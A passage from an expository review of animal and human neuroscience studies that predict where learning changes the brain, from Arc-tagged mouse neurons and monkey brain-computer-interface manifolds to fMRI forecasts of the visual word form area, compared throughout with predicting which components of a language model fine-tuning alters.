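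Arc shows only that a neuron was active during the test. A treated neuron might fire more easily in response to any sound, without storing the memory. Later researchers therefore killed or silenced the treated neurons after training. The mice then showed less fear of the tone, which showed that the memory had come to depend on those neurons.

Excitable neurons resemble the quiet neurons near their threshold that Konrad tried to identify in language models, since a small push is enough to activate either. A similar experiment on a language model would move the gates of randomly chosen neurons closer to opening just before fine-tuning, then count how many of those neurons were recruited. This would be a better test than Konrad's score of whether being near the threshold itself causes recruitment, because the score only ranks neurons that already differ in many ways.

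### Patterns of activity that limit learning

A forecast can also be about patterns of activity across many neurons. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two monkeys to move a computer cursor using only the activity of their motor cortex. A brain–computer interface recorded 85 to 91 neural units (one per electrode, each possibly including several neurons) and converted their activity into the cursor's velocity. The researchers chose the conversion rule, so they knew exactly how each pattern would move the cursor.

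Some units usually became active together, while some became active when others became less active. Ten dimensions, each a particular combination of units, captured most of this shared variation. The patterns that these dimensions can form make up what Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold.

An example with two neurons shows how a manifold could limit learning. Suppose the neurons' activities, a and b, are always equal, so that every pattern lies on the line a = b, which is the manifold. The table shows how fast the cursor would move under three conversion rules, where positive numbers mean right and negative numbers mean left.

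| Activity (a, b) | Familiar rule: a + b − 10 | New rule inside the manifold: 10 − a − b | New rule outside it: a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 8) | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| (8, 2), not yet seen | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Under the new rule inside the manifold, the monkey can still reach every target by using (2, 2) to go right and (8, 8) to go left. Under the rule outside it, no familiar pattern moves the cursor, so the monkey has to learn to activate one neuron without the other. In the actual experiment, the rules outside the manifold were less extreme, because the researchers chose new rules of both kinds that made control about equally hard at first.

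Each day, Sadtler and colleagues estimated the manifold while the monkey used a familiar rule, then switched to a new one. The monkeys regained much of their control in the 42 sessions with a rule inside the manifold, but learned little in the 54 sessions with a rule outside it. When the familiar rule returned, the monkeys briefly did worse only after sessions with a rule inside the manifold, another sign that they had learned something in those sessions.

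The two kinds of rule also required similar changes in individual units' preferred directions of movement, so the size of those changes doesn't explain the difference. Batista, one of the researchers, told NICHD, a US health institute that helped fund the work, that such limits might make it possible to predict which skills take longer to learn.

The same laboratories later analysed 48 sessions with rules inside the manifold, some of them with a third monkey. The monkeys produced almost the same set of patterns after learning as before, but used them for different movements, as in the two-neuron example. The researchers also calculated how quickly the monkeys would reach the targets if they could only reuse old patterns. The predicted times did not differ significantly from the real ones. The monkeys should have done considerably better if they had been able to produce the best possible patterns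 within the manifold, including new ones.

This is among the best forecasts in the animal research, because it uses only the new rule and the patterns from before learning. It predicts which patterns will be available and how good the animal will become, but not which connections will change. The manifold also does not fully explain how well animals learn, since monkeys learned some rules inside it much better than others that fitted it equally well.

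The limit also weakens with practice. Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill* describes a 2019 experiment in which Oby and colleagues gave monkeys longer to learn. Over several days, the monkeys learned rules outside the manifold by producing new patterns of activity. Because the researchers had set the rule, they could tell that the new patterns caused the better control. A forecast based on the old patterns can therefore be wrong about a week of learning even if it was right about the first afternoon.

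Two models suggest how connections between neurons may change during learning. In *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, Wärnberg and Kumar (2019) found that producing patterns outside the manifold required much larger changes in connection strengths than producing patterns inside it, which would explain why learning the outside patterns takes longer. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) showed that a network can learn by changing the connections among its own neurons while keeping nearly the same manifold. If brains work this way, correctly predicting that the patterns will stay the same would not mean that the connections will too.

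## Which brain regions change when people are trained

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in healthy people, so human studies of training mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The results are much coarser than the animal recordings, but researchers have used scans of children who could not yet read to predict where an area for written words would be three years later.

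An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become more active. It divides the brain into voxels, blocks two or three millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers can average the activity over a region or compare the pattern across its voxels. If training changes two voxels from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the average stays at 2 but the pattern reverses. If it changes them to (5, 3), the average doubles, but the old and new patterns remain perfectly correlated.

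### How the task affects where change appears

In *Distributed Neural Plasticity for Shape Learning in the Human Visual Cortex*, Kourtzi, Betts and colleagues (2005) trained people to find shapes made of small striped patches against a background of similar patches. In one experiment, the background patches pointed in random directions, which camouflaged the shapes. In another, they all pointed the same way, so the shapes stood out. People practised on one set of shapes for three days. Before and after this training, the researchers scanned their brains while showing them both that set and an unpractised one.

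Practice on camouflaged shapes strengthened the response to them in early visual areas, including V1, and in the lateral occipital complex, a later region that analyses object shape. Practice on shapes that stood out weakened the response in the later region and had no detectable effect on the early areas. People improved by similar amounts in both experiments. Lee and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern in image networks, where training the first layers worked best when the new images were corrupted.

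People took longer over unpractised shapes in both experiments. This might explain some of the weaker response to practised shapes that stood out, but not the stronger response to practised shapes that were camouflaged. Also, fMRI is too slow to separate V1's immediate response from signals that return to it from later areas, so the learning may not have taken place in the early areas.

How people learn about an object also affects which brain regions change. Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009), in *Beyond Shape*, taught two groups of nine people about the same 72 artificial objects, called Ziggerins, for ten hours. One group learned to recognise individual Ziggerins, much as people recognise faces. The other learned to sort them quickly into six classes, which is more like recognising letters. Both groups then did the same tasks in the scanner.

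Learning to tell individual objects apart raised activity in a part of the right fusiform gyrus (a fold on the underside of the brain) that, on average across people, responds strongly to faces. Learning to sort objects into classes raised activity closer to the brain's midline and lowered it farther out. Knowing only the objects and the untrained brain would not have been enough to predict this difference.

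When Wong and colleagues located the face area separately in each person, activity there had not risen significantly. It had risen in neighbouring voxels that only partly overlapped with the face area, so even a forecast that named the face area for the first group would have been slightly wrong.

### Finger sequences and the motor cortex

Earlier studies of people learning finger movements had reported increases, decreases and shifts of activity in many brain regions. *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning* (Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen, 2020) tested these claims in an experiment with a preregistered design and hypotheses. Over five weeks, 26 people practised six sequences of nine finger presses, and their time per sequence fell from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds. Each person was scanned four times. In the first three scans, a moving line kept everyone at their original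 speed, because faster pressing could itself change brain activity and look like an effect of learning.

Average activity fell in premotor and parietal areas, which help plan and guide movements, and it fell more for practised sequences than for unpractised ones. It did not rise in any area that the task had activated at the start. The decrease could mean that these areas became less involved or did the same work more efficiently.

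The researchers also compared the pattern for each sequence across scans. Noise lowers the correlation between two patterns even if the underlying pattern is the same, so they estimated the noise separately. In a parietal area, the most likely correlation between the first two scans was 0.37 for practised sequences and about 0.6 for unpractised ones. Between weeks 2 and 5, practised and unpractised sequences did not differ significantly, so most of the extra reorganisation happened early.

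They found no such changes in the primary motor cortex (M1), which controls movements more directly. Its average activity and activity patterns stayed much the same. But other researchers have reported that stimulating M1 affects how well people retain motor skills, so a skill may depend on M1 even if M1's activity looks unchanged.

In *Motor Training Increases the Stability of Activation Patterns*, Huang, Zhen and colleagues (2013) had ten people practise a sequence of four finger taps with their left hand for five days. Their speed rose from 21 to 38 sequences in 30 seconds. Average activity in the primary motor cortex (M1) did not change, but its pattern for the practised sequence became more stable. The researchers measured stability by correlating the patterns from the odd and even runs of each scanning session, then subtracting the correlation between the practised and unpractised sequences.

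Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Huang and colleagues tested whether a pattern repeats within one session, while Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen tested whether it changes between sessions. A pattern can become more repeatable without changing. If S is the variance of the true pattern across voxels and N is the variance of the noise, two measurements have an expected correlation of

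S / (S + N)

With S = 1 and N = 1, the correlation is 0.5. If training halves the noise, the correlation rises to 0.67, although the true pattern is the same.

This does not fully reconcile the results. Berlot and colleagues also measured how far apart the patterns for different sequences were, relative to the noise. That distance should have grown if M1's patterns had become clearer, but it did not. Their experiment was also larger, and they repeated the main analyses without the trials with mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe no such check, and fewer mistakes after training could by themselves make activity more repeatable. Their two sequences also began with different fingers, so M1 might have represented single presses more consistently without storing the sequence. The evidence for a lasting change in M1's representation of sequences is therefore weak.

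### Forecasting the site of the word area

People who can read have a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds more to written words than to other images. This region, called the visual word form area, is a good test for a forecast because it appears only after people learn to read and is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone.

Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie (2019), in *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, describe an experiment that used a child's brain connections to predict the area's exact position. It had four steps:

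1. Scan 11 children at about age 5, before they can read, with diffusion imaging. This tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and gives an estimate of how strongly each voxel connects to other brain regions.
2. Scan them again at about age 8, and measure how much more each voxel responds to words than to drawings of objects.
3. Fit a model to ten of the children that predicts a voxel's response to words from its earlier connections.
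4. Apply the model to the remaining child's connections at age 5, and repeat the procedure for each child in turn.

The table shows how well three kinds of prediction correlated with a child's actual responses across voxels.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The child's own connections at age 5 | 0.44 |
| The other children's average response to words at age 8 | 0.25 |
| One other child's response to words at age 8 | 0.24 |

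The average of the other children plays the same role here as layer number does in a forecast for a neural network, because it captures what is common to everyone. The child's own connections were clearly a better predictor than this average. Some of the advantage may arise because differently shaped brains are hard to line up, which makes an average less precise.

Noise limits how well any forecast can score, as it does with fine-tuning. Predicting half of the age-8 data from the other half gave a correlation of 0.60, while predicting the same amount of data from connections gave 0.43. The researchers report that connections explained about 70% of the repeatable variation between voxels. Their average correlations suggest closer to 30%, because connections explained 0.43², or 18%, of all variation, and 60% of all variation was repeatable. The predicted word area was still close to the real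 one, with its points on average 1.3 millimetres from the nearest point of the real area.

The children's responses at age 5 were much less useful. The future word area did not yet respond more to letters than to faces or made-up letters, while a nearby face area already responded more to faces. But the researchers tested only those three kinds of image at that age, so they could have missed a subtler difference in the future word area's responses.

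*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) used more kinds of image and more frequent scans. Ten children had six or seven scans each, starting shortly before their first year of school. They saw words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo. The researchers identified the voxels that responded more strongly to words than to the other images in the last two sessions, about 4% of the region they searched, then checked how those voxels had responded in earlier sessions.

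These voxels showed no preference for words in the first scan but a clear one by the third, about two months after school began. Their earlier responses hardly distinguished them from other voxels, apart from a slight preference for tools that was significant in only two of the first five scans. Voxels that ended up preferring faces, houses, bodies or tools already had that preference at the start, and had responded less to words than other voxels. A forecaster could therefore have ruled out some voxels but would have had little basis for choosing among the rest.

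As children learned to read, their word voxels gained a stronger response to words and kept their earlier mild response to tools. Activity in some parietal and frontal regions rose in the first months of school and then declined, so a single scan at the end of the second year would have missed part of the change.

### Whether connections come before reading

The children's connections predict where their word area will be, but this is a correlation. Nobody altered the connections to see whether the area would move. Causal evidence comes from ferrets, where rerouting signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex gave that region many properties of visual cortex. But this change was far more drastic than the natural differences between children, and it affected a region that gets its main input from the senses.

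The relevant connections seem to exist soon after birth. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) used scans of babies less than a week old to measure which regions' activity rose and fell together at rest. It found that the likely site of the future word area was already more closely linked to language regions than neighbouring visual areas were.

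Learning to read may also change some connections. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that the word area's distinctive connection to Broca's area, a frontal language region, emerged at age 6, when children usually start learning to read. The word area's connections to language regions further back in the brain did not change with age. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* reports stronger connections with the emerging word area in beginning readers than in children who could not yet read. A scan of a child who already reads may therefore include both connections that guided the change and connections that the change produced, so a fair forecast requires a scan taken before the child learned to read.

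### Whether training strengthens existing differences

In some of the monkey experiments, the neurons most informative about a task changed most. Brants and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar effect in human voxels in *How learning might strengthen existing visual object representations in human object-selective cortex*. An earlier experiment, *Discrimination Training Alters Object Representations in Human Extrastriate Cortex* (Op de Beeck, Baker and colleagues, 2006), could not test for this effect because it had not measured how well voxels distinguished the objects within a set.

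Twelve people learned to tell apart objects within two of three unfamiliar sets, called smoothies, spikies and cubies. After training, patterns in object-selective cortex contained more information about the differences they had learned. The patterns from before training also carried over to those from afterwards. In a simple version of this idea, training doubles every existing difference. A difference of 2 between one voxel's responses to two kinds of smoothie would become 4, and a difference of 0.5 in another voxel would become 1. Ranking the voxels by their original differences would correctly predict which one changes more.

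Simulations showed that the results were consistent with this kind of strengthening, but did not rule out other explanations. The conclusion fits a review by Op de Beeck and Baker, who argue that visual training in adults makes moderate, widespread changes to existing representations.

This result need not conflict with the reading studies, where earlier responses were a poor guide, because Brants and colleagues measured responses to the very distinctions people were about to learn. The reading studies mostly compared broad categories such as faces and tools, and a voxel could distinguish small arrangements of lines well without preferring any of those categories. Adults learning about new objects also face a smaller task than children who have to connect shapes with speech.

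Experiments on monkeys provide a partial check, because researchers can control what the animals see and learn. Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone (2014) trained young monkeys on symbols. According to Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie, eight months of this training produced areas that responded selectively to the trained images, in somewhat similar places in different monkeys. The monkeys weren't learning to connect the symbols with spoken language, so the explanation for the location of the human word area can't fully explain where these areas formed. Something already present in the monkeys' brains probably influenced the location, but the similarity alone doesn't show whether that was connections, existing responses to shapes, or something else.

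Op de Beeck and colleagues also describe monkeys raised without seeing faces, which developed no face areas but had normal responses to hands. The brain's initial organisation may therefore determine where a face area would form, but the area forms only with experience. What people use a stimulus for also affects where the brain becomes selective for it. When people learned to read with faces standing in for written symbols, their brains became more selective for those faces on the left side than on the right, where face areas are usually stronger.

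### Predicting who will learn

Many studies use scans from before training to predict how well people will learn, rather than to find which brain regions change. In *Neural Pattern Similarity in the Left IFG and Fusiform* (Qu, Qian and colleagues, 2017), 24 Chinese students spent 12 days learning 30 words of an artificial language. Before training, they were scanned while seeing the same words twice. Those whose brain patterns were more alike both times, in part of the left frontal lobe and in the fusiform gyrus, later named words and pictures faster.

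After training, average activity had risen in the left frontal region but not detectably in the fusiform gyrus, even though the fusiform gyrus helped to predict who would be fast. A region might predict success because it provides good input to another region that changes, or because its activity reflects something general, such as attention.

*Neural processing of vision and language in kindergarten* reports a similar prediction for 48 children. Those with stronger responses to faces in several brain regions read more fluently two years later, but responses to written words did not predict fluency. Like Luo and colleagues' work on fine-tuning, these studies predict performance but not where training causes changes.

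### How far the comparison with networks goes

The reading study suggests a test for language models. A researcher could rank components by how strongly they connect to the parts a new task will need, then check whether this ranking predicts which components fine-tuning changes better than a ranking based on activations alone. Connections might help because the error signal in a gradient step reaches a component through them.

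But the success of connections as predictors in children is not evidence that they would work for the same reason in a network. Neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything equivalent to backpropagation. A child's brain also grows between the ages of 5 and 8, while a model's architecture normally stays fixed during fine-tuning.

Brain scans are also far too coarse to support forecasts about individual neurons. A single voxel contains more neurons than all the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small combined, and the connections inside it could change considerably without altering its total activity. fMRI measures activity, not the strength of individual connections, so it can't show the equivalent of the weight changes that researchers can measure exactly in an artificial network.

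Small samples are another problem. In a standard test of before-and-after differences in ten people, the average change has to be at least 0.72 times the standard deviation of people's changes to be significant at the usual threshold. With 26 people, 0.40 times is enough. If the true ratio is 0.3, any significant increase found in ten people will overestimate it at least twofold. Developers can check whether a result repeats by fine-tuning the same starting model many times, but researchers can't return a child who has learned to read to the same starting point and train them again.

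Publication bias can distort the evidence further, because researchers and journals tend to favour striking new results. Berlot and colleagues point to a review of motor learning that put the evidence for increases in activity in its main text and the matching evidence for decreases in a supplement. Predictions about the effects of practice that rely on published results would probably include too many increases. Registering predictions in advance makes failures harder to leave out. Berlot and colleagues had predicted that practice would make the patterns for different sequences more distinct, but reported that it did not at the controlled speed.
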